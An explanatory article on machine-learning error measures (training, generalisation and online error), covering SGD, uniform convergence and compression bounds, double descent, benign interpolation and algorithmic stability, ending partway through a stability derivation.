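# Training Error, Generalisation Error and Online Error in Machine Learning

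## What are training error and generalisation error, and which one is learning meant to reduce?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which people build a program by fitting it to data instead of writing out its rules by hand. To build a spam filter, for example, developers start with emails that users have already marked as spam or as wanted, and a computer searches for a rule that reproduces those marks. The filter is meant for new emails, since the old ones are already marked. Its *training error* is its error rate on the emails used to build it, which anyone who has the filter and those emails can compute. Its *generalisation error* is the error rate to expect on a new email. Nobody can compute this exactly, because it depends on emails nobody has seen.

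### Examples, models and losses

An *example*, written z, is one item of data, usually an input with its correct answer, such as an email and its label or a flat's floor area and its price. A *model* is a rule that turns inputs into predictions, and its *parameters*, a list of numbers written θ, determine the rule. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) uses the standard setup, in which all examples come from one unknown probability distribution. The *training set* consists of n examples drawn independently from that distribution.

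A *loss* L(z, θ) is a number that says how wrong the model with parameters θ is on example z. For a yes-or-no question the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a quantity such as a price, the usual choice is the square of the distance between the prediction and the true value. The generalisation error is the expected loss on a new example:

C(θ) = E[L(z, θ)]

Here E stands for the average over every example the distribution could produce, each weighted by its probability. The training error is the plain average over the n examples in hand:

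(1/n) · [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(zₙ, θ)]

With the 0-1 loss, C(θ) is the probability that the model gets a new example wrong, and the training error is the fraction of the training set that it gets wrong. The *generalisation gap* is the generalisation error minus the training error.

Generalisation error is also called risk, expected risk or population loss, and training error is also called empirical risk. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), some writers use "generalization error" for the gap between the two errors. Here it always means C(θ).

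Training is the search for a good θ. The workhorse method is *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which Bengio (2012), in *Practical Recommendations for Gradient-Based Training of Deep Architectures*, writes as a one-line rule:

θ ← θ − ε · ∂L(z, θ)/∂θ

The last factor, the gradient, measures how the loss on z would change if each parameter moved a little. The rule moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that one example, and ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, people average the gradient over a small group of examples, a *mini-batch*, before each step; Bengio gives 32 as a good default size. A *pass*, or epoch, is one run through the whole training set, so 64,000 examples in mini-batches of 32 give 2,000 steps per pass. People usually make many passes over a finite training set, but they may make only one if it is very large,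 so that each example is used for a single update.

### Why a perfect training error can be worthless

Low training error is not a sufficient aim for learning, even though each step of SGD on a training set pushes towards it. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) describes a function that looks up its input among the training examples, returns the stored answer if it finds one, and otherwise returns an arbitrary label. Provided that no input occurs twice with different answers, this function has zero training error, the lowest possible, but it offers no guarantee of correct answers on inputs outside the training set.

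Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026) measured such a table in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, as a control in a study of small neural networks that learn arithmetic. The task was to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder on division by 113. The table stored the answers to 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs and, by a tie-breaking rule, answered 0 for every other pair. Across five random choices of the stored pairs, it got between 68 and 81 of the 8,939 unseen pairs right, or 0.76% to 0.91%. Guessing at random among the 113 answers would score 0.88%.

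By the definition above, the table's generalisation error is about 69%, not 99%, because a pair picked at random from all 12,769 is one of the stored ones 30% of the time. Memorisation helps to the extent that the same inputs recur. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a student who has memorised the answers to past exam papers. She may freeze at a question she has never seen, but if the examiners reuse old questions, she will outdo a classmate who studied in some other way. Exact repeats are rare among emails, photographs and other realistically complex inputs, so a lookup table is close to useless for them.

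Bengio concludes that the goal of learning is neither a low training error nor a low value of the training criterion. The training criterion is the quantity the algorithm minimises, often the training error plus a penalty on large parameters, and he calls it a surrogate for generalisation error. He adds that there is no hard guarantee that a low value of the criterion brings a low generalisation error, since that depends on whether the family of models and the criterion suit the task. He also notes that training error and generalisation error approach each other as the number of examples grows, as long as the number of parameters stays small by comparison.

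Bottou and colleagues agree on the aim, calling expected risk "the true measure of interest". But because the distribution is unknown, they say the only workable course is to set up a substitute problem from the available examples. Practitioners often replace the loss as well. The 0-or-1 loss jumps from one value to the other, which makes it hard to minimise by small steps, so they use a smooth loss such as the log-loss, which grows steadily as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A developer who wants few mistakes on future emails may therefore minimise the log-loss on past emails.

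No theorem establishes that generalisation error is the right criterion. The case for it rests on what people want models for: they already have the answers to the training examples, and they build the model to get answers they lack. Generalisation error is therefore the right criterion only if the distribution in its definition matches the data the model will be used on, and the loss measures what its users care about. A filter with a low C(θ) for last year's email may do badly on this year's.

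Learning is meant to reduce generalisation error, which is training error plus the generalisation gap. Much of the theory is about bounding the gap, but a small gap does not ensure a low generalisation error. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives the example of an untrained neural network, which does about equally badly on the training set and on new data, so its gap is small while its generalisation error may be very large. In *overfitting*, the gap is large because the model fits accidents of the training examples, and its training error falls while its generalisation error stays high or rises.

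### Measuring error on examples the model has not learned from

The usual way to estimate C(θ) is to set some examples aside before training begins. This *held-out set* plays no part in the choice of θ, and the average loss on it estimates the generalisation error. Bottou and colleagues quote a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, that says how good the estimate is for the 0-or-1 loss. If somebody fixes a model first and then tests it on n independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − η the average on those examples lies within

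√( ln(2/η) / 2n )

of the generalisation error. For 10,000 held-out examples and η = 0.05 this comes to 0.014, so a measured error rate of 8% means a true one between about 6.6% and 9.4%, with at most a 5% chance of being wrong. The same formula says nothing about training error, because the search for θ used those very examples and the model was not fixed beforehand.

A held-out set becomes less reliable the more developers use it to choose between models. If they train twenty models and keep the one that does best on the held-out set, that set no longer gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's generalisation error, as Bengio warns. Common practice is therefore to split the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between models and a test set for the final measurement.

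*Online error* can be measured without setting data aside. Examples arrive one at a time, and the computer records the current model's loss on each before using it to update the parameters, so every measurement is on an example the model has not yet learned from. Bengio lists online error alongside validation error as out-of-sample data that can be used to choose a learning rate or model size. *OEUVRE* (2025), a recent refinement, evaluates each new example on two successive models that have not yet trained on it, whereas earlier methods used one. The *running average* is the mean of all online errors so far, or of a recent stretch of them. Under two conditions on the data, it can stand in for a held-out measurement, but showing this requires a separate proof.

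The first condition is that the data are *stationary*, meaning that the distribution that produces the examples does not change over time. The second is that they are *independent*, meaning that knowing the earlier examples tells you nothing about the next one. The abbreviation "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed, covers both. Repeated throws of one die satisfy both conditions. If somebody swaps the die for a loaded one halfway through, the throws are still independent but no longer stationary. Successive frames of a film are not independent, because each frame looks much like the one before it, even if the general mix of films never changes. Bengio treats i.i.d. examples as a simplification and says that successive examples in a real stream, such as text and images harvested from the web, are correlated.

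### The error of a model and the error of a method

C(θ) is the generalisation error of one particular θ, learned from one training set. Another n examples from the same distribution would have given a different θ with a different generalisation error. The average of C(θ) over all the training sets of size n that the distribution might have produced is a second quantity, which describes the training method. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the two and explain who needs each. Someone about to deploy a specific model wants that model's error, while a researcher comparing methods may want the average. A model can be better or worse than its method's average, as *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) points out, and the training set alone is not enough to tell by how much.

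A small learning problem illustrates all of these quantities. Suppose the examples are numbers drawn independently from a distribution with mean μ and variance 1, and the learner must predict the next one without knowing μ. Its model has a single parameter, the prediction m, which training sets to the mean of the n examples seen so far. The loss is the squared difference between m and the number being predicted.

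Take the generalisation error first. A new number x misses m partly because x scatters around μ and partly because m is not quite μ. The new number is independent of the old ones, so the two parts simply add:

C(m) = 1 + (m − μ)²

The generalisation error of one trained model is 1 + (m − μ)², where m is the mean of the past numbers. It is 1 if m equals μ, and 1.25 if m is half a unit off. No prediction can get below 1, because the new number varies randomly with variance 1. So a generalisation error well above zero does not prove that the model learned badly. The average of n independent numbers with variance 1 has variance 1/n, so the expected value of (m − μ)² is 1/n, and the expected generalisation error of the method is 1 + 1/n.

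For the training error, a standard identity relates the squared distances from m to the squared distances from μ:

Σ(xᵢ − m)² = Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

The first term on the right averages n and the second averages n · (1/n) = 1, so the sum of squared training losses averages n − 1. Dividing by n gives an expected training error of 1 − 1/n.

For n = 10, the method has an expected training error of 0.9 and an expected generalisation error of 1.1. The best possible prediction, μ itself, would have an expected error of 1 on both old and new numbers. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (2012), a statistical review of the contest to predict film ratings, extends this result to linear models with p parameters, of which the mean is the case p = 1. If the noise has variance σ², the expected total squared error is (n − p)σ² on the training data and (n + p)σ² on new answers to the same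 inputs.

These figures are averages over training sets, and the errors for a single set of ten numbers can differ from them. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the training error exceeds the generalisation error in a little over a quarter of training sets, because the ten numbers happened to be widely scattered. When n = 1, the mean of the past is just the one number in the training set, so taking the mean is the same as using a lookup table. The training error is then always 0, and the expected generalisation error is 2, twice the expected error from predicting μ.

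## Why is the error on past data usually lower than the error on new data?

In the last section's number-guessing example, training error averaged 1 − 1/n and generalisation error 1 + 1/n. The gap arose because the learner used the same numbers both to set its prediction and to score it. Any method that fits a model to examples and then scores it on the same examples has this problem to some degree.

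### How choosing a model biases its training error

Take first a model θ that somebody fixed before seeing any of the data, and write Ĉ(θ) for its average loss on n examples. Each example comes from the distribution, so the expected loss on each is C(θ), and the expected average is the same:

E[Ĉ(θ)] = (1/n) · [C(θ) + … + C(θ)] = C(θ)

Statisticians call such an estimate *unbiased*. It may be too high or too low on a particular set of examples, but it is correct on average.

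The argument requires θ to be the same whichever examples are drawn, but training uses those examples to choose θ̂, so a different z₁ could have led to a different θ̂. The expected loss of θ̂ on z₁ therefore need not equal its expected loss on a new example.

A short proof gives the direction of the bias. Suppose the learner has a set of models to choose from and picks the one with the lowest training error. For any fixed model θ in the set, and whatever the examples,

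min Ĉ ≤ Ĉ(θ)

because a minimum cannot exceed any member of the set. Taking expected values on both sides gives E[min Ĉ] ≤ C(θ). This is true for every θ in the set, including the one with the lowest generalisation error, so

E[min Ĉ] ≤ min C

When the model with the lowest training error is chosen from a set, its training error is, on average, no higher than the generalisation error of the best model in the set, meaning the one that generalises best. The best model's generalisation error is no higher than the chosen model's. The chosen model's average training error equals the best model's generalisation error only if the best model also has the lowest training error on practically every set of examples.

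The proof is about averages over training sets, so on a particular set the training error can be higher than the error on new data, as it was in over a quarter of cases in the number-guessing example. The proof also assumes that the learner finds the minimum training error. SGD may not reach that minimum, but each step still pushes the loss down on examples that later count towards the training error.

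In 1986 the statistician Bradley Efron named this bias *optimism*, according to *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021). For squared loss he also found its size. Suppose the training inputs stay as they are and the world produces a fresh answer to each. Then the expected error on the fresh answers exceeds the expected training error by

(2/n) · [Cov(y₁, ŷ₁) + … + Cov(yₙ, ŷₙ)]

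where ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for example i, and the covariance measures how far that prediction moves with the answer yᵢ it was fitted to. To see why, expand the squares. Everything cancels except the product of answer and prediction, and only the old answer had any influence on the prediction. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, point out that the formula needs no assumptions about the fitting method. In the number-guessing example each number makes up 1/n of the mean, so each covariance is 1/n and the gap is 2/n, as before. For a lookup table, which copies every answer whole, the gap is 2σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the answers.

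### The best of a thousand guesses

A model chosen for its low training error can have a much higher generalisation error, even when no model has learned anything. Suppose somebody labels 100 examples by tossing a fair coin, and 1,000 rules each guess the labels at random. Every rule has a generalisation error of 50%. On the 100 examples, each rule makes 50 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of the 1,000 rules makes about 34 mistakes on average, a little more than three standard deviations below the mean. Its training error is therefore about 34%, but it will still be wrong on about half of new examples.

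The bias grows slowly with the number of rules. On 100 coin tosses, the best of 10 rules errs on about 42% of the tosses and the best of 100 on about 37.5%. The bias shrinks as the number of tosses grows. On 10,000 tosses, the best of 1,000 rules errs on about 48.4%.

### Regression with more and more inputs

Real training adjusts parameters instead of picking a rule from a list, and the number of parameters then has an effect similar to that of the number of rules. Least-squares regression has exact formulas for this effect. Each example has d inputs drawn from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and its answer is a weighted sum of those inputs plus random noise of variance 1. The learner sees n examples and picks the d weights that minimise the squared training error.

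The last section gave two expected errors for linear models, which here come to 1 − d/n on the training examples and 1 + d/n on fresh answers to the same inputs. The first follows from treating the n answers as one point in n-dimensional space. The predictions that d weights can produce fill a d-dimensional flat surface in that space, and least squares picks the point on it nearest to the answers. The noise spreads equally in all n directions. The fit absorbs the part along the surface, and the part in the other n − d directions remains as error, a fraction (n − d)/n = 1 − d/n of the noise.

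On a new example, the error consists of the new noise, with variance 1, plus the effect of having estimated the weights imperfectly. Patil and colleagues give the derivation, which uses a standard result on the average inverse of a random matrix, and the expected generalisation error comes to 1 + d/(n − d − 1). None of the three formulas depends on the true weights. For n = 100 they give:

| Inputs d | Training error | Error on fresh answers to the old inputs | Generalisation error |
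|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.02 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.90 | 11 |

The error in Efron's setting (third column) is close to the generalisation error when d is small and far below it when d = 90. With 90 weights and 100 examples, some combinations of inputs hardly vary among the training examples, so the data give little information about their effect and the fitted weights there are mostly noise. New inputs vary along those combinations as much as along any others, so the noisy weights cause large errors in the predictions. At d = 99 the formula divides by zero, and the expected generalisation error is infinite.

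Training error falls steadily down the table while the model gets worse, so a developer who chose the number of inputs by training error would choose the worst of these models.

### A bound for all the models at once

The last section gave Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the distance between average loss and generalisation error for a model fixed in advance. It can be extended to a model chosen on the data if the learner chooses from a finite set of K models. Ask for each model separately that its chance of straying outside the bound be at most η/K. The chance that at least one of the K models strays is then at most the sum of these, which is η. So for the 0-or-1 loss, with probability at least 1 − η, the training error of every model in the set lies within

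ε = √( ln(2K/η) / 2n )

of its generalisation error. This is a *uniform convergence* bound. Because it covers all the models simultaneously, it covers whichever one the learner picks, however it picks.

For the 1,000 coin-guessing rules, with n = 100 and η = 0.05, ε is 0.23. A training error of 34% is therefore compatible with a generalisation error of up to 57%, a range that includes the true 50%. The formula for a single model, which ignores the other 999 candidates, gives an ε of only 0.136 and leads to the wrong conclusion that the rule errs on less than 48% of new examples.

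The bound also justifies picking θ̂, the model with the lowest training error. If θ* is the model with the lowest generalisation error, then C(θ̂) ≤ Ĉ(θ̂) + ε ≤ Ĉ(θ*) + ε ≤ C(θ*) + 2ε. The first and last steps use the bound, and the middle one holds because θ̂ has the lowest training error. If every model in the set is bad, the learner picks a bad one but can tell from its high training error.

Most useful sets of models are infinite, so for these the theory replaces K with a measure of *capacity*, which is how flexibly the set can fit arbitrary labels. The best-known measure for yes-or-no questions is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the largest number of points that the models can label in every possible way. For straight lines dividing a plane, it is 3. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a philosophical study of the theory, Sterkenburg,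 Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) set out the central theorem that a set of models has the uniform convergence property, whatever the distribution, if and only if its capacity is finite. They add that capacity need not correspond to the number of parameters. For example, the curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, but infinite VC dimension.

### Why the bounds are vacuous for large neural networks

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1 or more on the gap is uninformative, and theorists call it *vacuous*. Counting parameters gives a bound far above 1 for an ordinary image classifier. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a small version of the Inception network, with 1,649,402 parameters, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. If each parameter takes 32 bits, there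 are 2 to the power of 52.8 million possible networks, and the formula above gives an ε of about 19.

A better count would not fix this kind of bound, as the main experiment in the same paper showed. Zhang and colleagues replaced the label of every training image with a random one and retrained the same network with the same settings. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images both times. On test images, it scored 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, no better than chance, after training on the random ones. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on over a million images with random labels from 1,000 categories.

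The VC dimension of a network depends on what the network can represent, not on the labels. A bound based on it must therefore be as large for the true labels as for the random ones, where the gap was 90 percentage points. The same is true of Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of models can fit random labels on the given inputs.

One remedy is to count only the networks that training reaches on real data, which may be a small fraction of those that the architecture allows. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs cases in which even this fails. The simplest is a linear classifier. Each input has a few coordinates that reveal the label and a very large number that contain only noise. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1, so the learned weights include the noise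 from every training example.

The classifier's score times the label is positive when the answer is correct. For a new example, this product is about 4, which comes from the informative coordinates. The example's noise adds almost nothing because it matches none of the noise copies in the classifier. A training example gets the same 4 plus about 32 from matching the copy of its own noise. If the sign of the noise is reversed in all the training examples, the product becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, and the same classifier gets all of them wrong. The reversed data set is exactly as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric around zero.

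So a classifier with almost no generalisation error has 100% error on an ordinary data set. A uniform convergence bound can exclude a small fraction of data sets, but it must exclude the same ones for every model. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that the bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, where ε is now the classifier's tiny error on new data, even if the bound covers only the classifiers that training would produce.

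They also tested published bounds on networks trained to read handwritten digits. The test error fell roughly as n^−0.43, where n is the number of training examples, while the bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the error would fall by a factor of 2.7 and the bounds would grow by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The bounds behaved better when training used larger mini-batches.

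Nagarajan and Kolter proved that, for particular constructed problems, uniform bounds that limit, in both directions, the gap between training error and error on new data must be vacuous. They say that uniform convergence may still work when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates their result, crediting them with proving that any uniform bound over a fixed set of models must be vacuous in deep learning.

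### Models that fit every example and still predict well

A model with zero training error *interpolates* its data. In the regression table, the generalisation error rose sharply as the model approached interpolation, reaching 11 at d = 90 and getting worse beyond that. Yet Zhang's network fitted all its training images and still classified most new ones correctly.

The regression example can be carried past the point where d reaches n. With more weights than examples, infinitely many settings fit the training data exactly, so the outcome depends on which one the method picks. Zhang and colleagues point out that for linear models SGD ends at the exact fit with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. Suppose the d inputs are independent with variance 1, and let B be the sum of the squared true weights. For d of at least n + 2, the expected generalisation error of that smallest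 fit is

1 + n/(d − n − 1) + (1 − n/d) · B

The middle term is the error added by fitting the noise. With n = 100 it is 11.1 at d = 110, 1.01 at d = 200 and 0.11 at d = 1,000. It shrinks because a fit with more weights spreads the noise more thinly over them, so the noise disturbs each new prediction less. The last term is the part of the true relationship that cannot be learned from 100 examples, and it grows from 9% of B at d = 110 to 90% at d = 1,000. On this data, fitting the noise therefore does the largest model little harm, but the model does little better than always predicting zero.

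A model that fits its training data exactly can still predict well when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. For linear models, *Double descent for least-squares interpolation on contaminated data* (2026) summarises the theory, which also requires the true relationship to lie along a few of the directions in which the inputs vary strongly. One part of the fit then makes predictions along those directions, while the other fits the noise along many weak directions and adds little to the error on new data. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes the same effect for a single training example. Replacing the example can change the fitted model noticeably, but mostly in directions that matter little on average.

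In the regression example, the error due to noise rises as d approaches n and falls once d exceeds n. Researchers use the term *double descent* when generalisation error falls, rises to a peak and falls again as models grow. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just large enough to fit every example. Patil and colleagues simulated double descent with 100 examples and between 1 and 300 inputs. The true relationship was not linear, so extra inputs helped the model approximate it, and the best predictions came from a model with more weights than examples.

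Neural networks can show the same pattern. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026), networks of varying width learned CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise, and the test loss of single networks had the familiar peak. Averaging the predictions of several networks sampled with a noisy form of SGD removed the peak. This is good evidence that the peak comes from *variance*, the differences between models produced by equally good training runs, because averaging removes those differences but keeps the mistakes the models share. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, gives the same explanation and warns that double descent does not mean larger models always generalise better. According to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the theory is rigorous for linear models and some close relatives, but there is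 still no complete account of the general case.

### A large gap does not make a bad model

When labels are noisy, a model that interpolates its training data must have a substantial gap between training and generalisation error, however good it is. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that if noise makes the best possible model err on a fraction q of new examples, then any model with zero training error has a generalisation error of at least q. The gap is therefore at least q, however much data the model was trained on.

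Suppose 20% of labels are wrong. One model fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and errs on 21% of new examples. Another errs on 35% of the training examples and 36% of the new ones. The first model is far better to use because it makes fewer errors on new examples, even though its gap is 21 points and the second model's is 1. The gap measures how far training error underestimates generalisation error, not whether fitting the noise did any harm. Finding that out requires comparing the model's generalisation error with that of an alternative, such as a smaller model or the same model after less training.

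Researchers call the harmless case *benign overfitting*. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", because "overfitting" already implies a bad result.

Fitting noise often raises the error on new data. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks always reached zero training error, but their test error rose steadily, reaching 90% when all labels were random. *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026) points out that almost all proofs of benign overfitting in neural networks assume data with many more dimensions than examples, and that a fixed number of dimensions is often more realistic.

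### Did deep learning overturn the classical theory?

Zhang and colleagues saw their results as a conceptual challenge to statistical learning theory. The usual measures of capacity could not distinguish a network that generalised from one that had memorised random labels. Standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalties on large weights, did not explain the difference either, because they improved test accuracy only somewhat and networks trained without them still generalised well.

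Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that theorists already had the right tools but were looking at the wrong ones. He traces double descent back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, three decades before it became well known in machine learning. He also reproduces the supposedly new phenomena in simple models, such as a polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. This model fits simple data with a simple curve but can also fit pure noise exactly.

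For a theorem, Wilson turns to a variation on the finite bound above. Instead of giving each of the K models the same share η/K of the permitted failure probability, assign each model θ a weight P(θ) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and give it the share P(θ)·η. The same proof then shows that, with probability at least 1 − η, every model satisfies

C(θ) ≤ Ĉ(θ) + √( [ln(1/P(θ)) + ln(1/η)] / 2n )

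With equal weights, this is the earlier bound in one direction. With unequal weights, the total number of models no longer matters, only the weight of the one that training finds. A natural choice is to give more weight to models with shorter descriptions. If a code fixed in advance can store a model in b bits, that model gets the weight 2^−b. A network with millions of parameters can then have a small bound if it compresses well. Wilson cites a 2022 result in which Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a closely related method to obtain a bound of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 error of such a network, valid with at least 95% probability.

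With 50,000 examples and η = 0.05, the formula gives a penalty of 10 percentage points if the network can be compressed to about 1,440 bits, or 180 bytes. The Inception network above takes up 6.6 million bytes uncompressed, so it would have to shrink by a factor of about 37,000 while keeping its predictions. Wilson argues that such compressed networks are often nearly as accurate as the originals, and notes that some newer bounds for language models do not rely on this kind of compression.

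Sterkenburg and colleagues accept the mathematics but dispute the explanation. Classical theory relates the gap to the capacity of a whole set of models, without assuming that simple models tend to fit the world better. The new accounts rely instead on the simplicity of the individual model that training finds, which depends on the code used to describe the model. A bound based on P is tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be short under P. The main question is then why real data should allow such models, which the theorem does not explain.

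Wilson's answer to the worry about codes is that changing the programming language adds at most a few kilobytes to a model's description, which is negligible next to data sets that can run to terabytes. That works for very large data sets, but on CIFAR-10 a single extra kilobyte would raise the 10-point penalty above to about 26 points, so the choice of code matters a great deal there. To explain why real data suit short models, he cites experiments by Micah Goldblum and colleagues, who found that both neural networks and real-world data tend towards low complexity. This finding supports his account, but the data's tendency towards low complexity is the kind of assumption that Sterkenburg and colleagues say the explanation needs.

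Two other papers question whether a tight bound explains anything. *Position* (2025), an audit of such measures, finds that the complexity term in a leading compression bound stays almost flat as the training set grows, although learning gets easier with more data. It also argues that some bounds are tight only because the compressed network has a large training error, whereas the original has almost none. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about PAC-Bayes bounds, which include Lotfi's and apply the same idea to a probability distribution over models.

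The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wilson concedes that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not account for benign overfitting, and Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theorems are mathematics, so experiments cannot refute them. The theorems give a guarantee when capacity is low and do not rule out good predictions when it is high. The experiments did refute a rule of thumb, which Wilson quotes from a standard textbook, that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

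Developers still need to measure error on new data, even with these bounds. In Zhang's experiments, the Inception network and a plainer network with three hidden layers both reached 100% training accuracy without regularisation, but their test errors were 14% and 48% respectively. Training error therefore gave no reason to prefer one to the other. Wilson's method could give a bound on each network's generalisation error, but only after somebody had trained the network and found a way to compress it.

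## Can a learner reduce generalisation error directly?

Nobody can compute the generalisation error C(θ), so most training lowers it indirectly, by lowering the training error and trying to keep the gap between the two small. SGD can lower C(θ) directly if it uses each example only once, because its steps then follow the slope of C(θ) on average. However, few learners have unlimited data, and those that reuse examples lose this property.

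### Penalties and early stopping

*Regularisation* is any change to training that is intended to lower generalisation error, though it usually raises training error. The most common form adds a penalty on large parameters, such as a constant λ times the sum of their squares. In SGD, this squared penalty is equivalent to *weight decay*, where each step also shrinks every parameter by a small fraction. In *early stopping*, the developer halts training before the training error reaches its minimum, usually when the error on a validation set stops falling.

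Both methods work on the number-guessing problem. The learner predicts a new number from the mean of ten earlier ones, with an expected training error of 0.9 and an expected generalisation error of 1.1. Suppose the true mean μ is 0.5 and the learner adds the penalty λm² to the training error, with λ = 0.4. The m that minimises this sum is the mean of the ten numbers divided by 1.4. The expected training error rises to 0.93 and the expected generalisation error falls to 1.07. The shrunken predictions are too low on average, but they vary less from one training set to another, and here that lowers the generalisation error more than the bias raises it.

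With early stopping, gradient descent on the training error starts at m = 0 and uses a learning rate of 0.05. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to the mean of the ten numbers. After 12 steps, m has covered 72% of the distance, compared with 71% under the penalty, so the expected errors are almost the same. If training continues for hundreds of steps, the expected generalisation error rises back to 1.1.

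The right amount of shrinkage depends on the unknown μ. If μ were 3, the same penalty would raise the expected generalisation error to 1.79. Developers therefore choose λ or the stopping time by validation error, which means holding out examples that could have been used for training.

### The gradient on a fresh example

The direct method rests on a short calculation by Bengio. Take the current parameters θ and draw a new example z that played no part in producing them. SGD computes the gradient ∂L(z, θ)/∂θ. If p(z) is the probability of drawing z, the average of this gradient over everything that might have been drawn is

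Σ p(z) · ∂L(z, θ)/∂θ = ∂/∂θ Σ p(z) · L(z, θ) = ∂C/∂θ

For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum. The first step holds because p(z) does not depend on θ, so the derivative of the weighted sum is the weighted sum of the derivatives. The gradient on one fresh example is therefore an unbiased estimate of the gradient of generalisation error. A similar argument, applied to the loss instead of its gradient, is the basis for using online error as an estimate of generalisation error.

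Bengio concludes that a learner with a stream of "non-repetitive training data" optimises generalisation error, though perhaps not in the best possible way. In the number-guessing problem, the gradient on a new number x is 2(m − x). Its average is 2(m − μ), which is the slope of C(m) = 1 + (m − μ)². The gradient on a single example can still point in the wrong direction. If m is 0, μ is 0.5 and the next number is −1, the step moves m away from μ. Averaging the gradients of a mini-batch of fresh examples reduces the scatter without changing the expected direction.

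With a learning rate of 1/(2t) at step t, the SGD rule for this problem is m ← m + (x − m)/t, the usual update for a running mean. One pass of SGD therefore ends at the mean of the n numbers, which also minimises the training error. The direct and indirect methods give the same model here, but not in general.

An unbiased direction does not by itself guarantee a good model, since the noise could swamp it. For *convex* losses, whose graphs are bowl-shaped with no separate dips, there is a classical guarantee due to Nemirovski and Yudin. Let θ* be the parameters with the lowest generalisation error, and suppose that SGD starts within a distance D of θ* and that no gradient g is longer than G. After one step, the squared distance to θ* is

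|θ − θ*|² − 2ε · g·(θ − θ*) + ε²|g|²

Because z is fresh, the average of g is the gradient of C. Convexity then makes the average of g·(θ − θ*) at least C(θ) − C(θ*), the excess error of the current model. So on average each step reduces the squared distance by at least 2ε times the excess error, less ε²G². The squared distance starts at no more than D² and cannot fall below zero, which limits the total excess error over n steps. With ε = D/(G√n), the average of all the parameter vectors along the way, written θ̄, satisfies

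E[C(θ̄)] ≤ C(θ*) + DG/√n

The bound contains neither the training error nor the number of parameters. For methods that minimise training error, *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (2021) gives a general guarantee that needs a number of examples proportional to the number of parameters.

### What changes on the second pass

Bengio's calculation requires z to be independent of θ, which is true at every step of the first pass. At the start of the second pass, θ already depends on z₁, so z₁ no longer behaves like a random draw from p(z) once θ is given. SGD now follows the gradient of the training error, which is the average gradient over the n examples already seen.

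In the number-guessing problem, after the first pass, m equals the mean of the ten numbers. The average of 2(m − xᵢ) over those numbers is then zero, while the slope of C, 2(m − μ), is almost never zero. More passes can make m jitter around the mean of the ten, which is fairly harmless, but they cannot bring it systematically closer to μ. In other problems, reusing the data may help, because one pass was not enough to learn what the data contain, or it may do harm by fitting noise.

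### Algorithmic stability

Theorists bound the harm by asking how much a single example can affect the trained model. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) use a definition from Bousquet and Elisseeff in *Train faster, generalize better*. A training method has *uniform stability* s if replacing one example in a training set never changes the resulting model's expected loss on any example by more than s.

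A method with uniform stability s has an expected generalisation gap of at most s. The proof compares two models, one trained on z₁, …, zₙ and the other on the same set with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example z′. Only the second model has trained on z′. Its expected loss on z′ equals the first model's expected loss on zᵢ, because all the examples come from the same distribution. The expected gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses on z′, and stability limits that difference to s.

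For SGD, imagine two runs that process the two training sets in the same order. At a random step, both runs use the same example with probability 1 − 1/n. If the loss is convex and *smooth*, meaning that its gradient changes gradually as the parameters change, and if the steps are small enough, a shared example cannot push the two parameter vectors further apart. On the one example that differs, the distance between them grows by at most 2εG. Adding this up over T steps gives

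expected gap ≤ (2G²/n) · (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)

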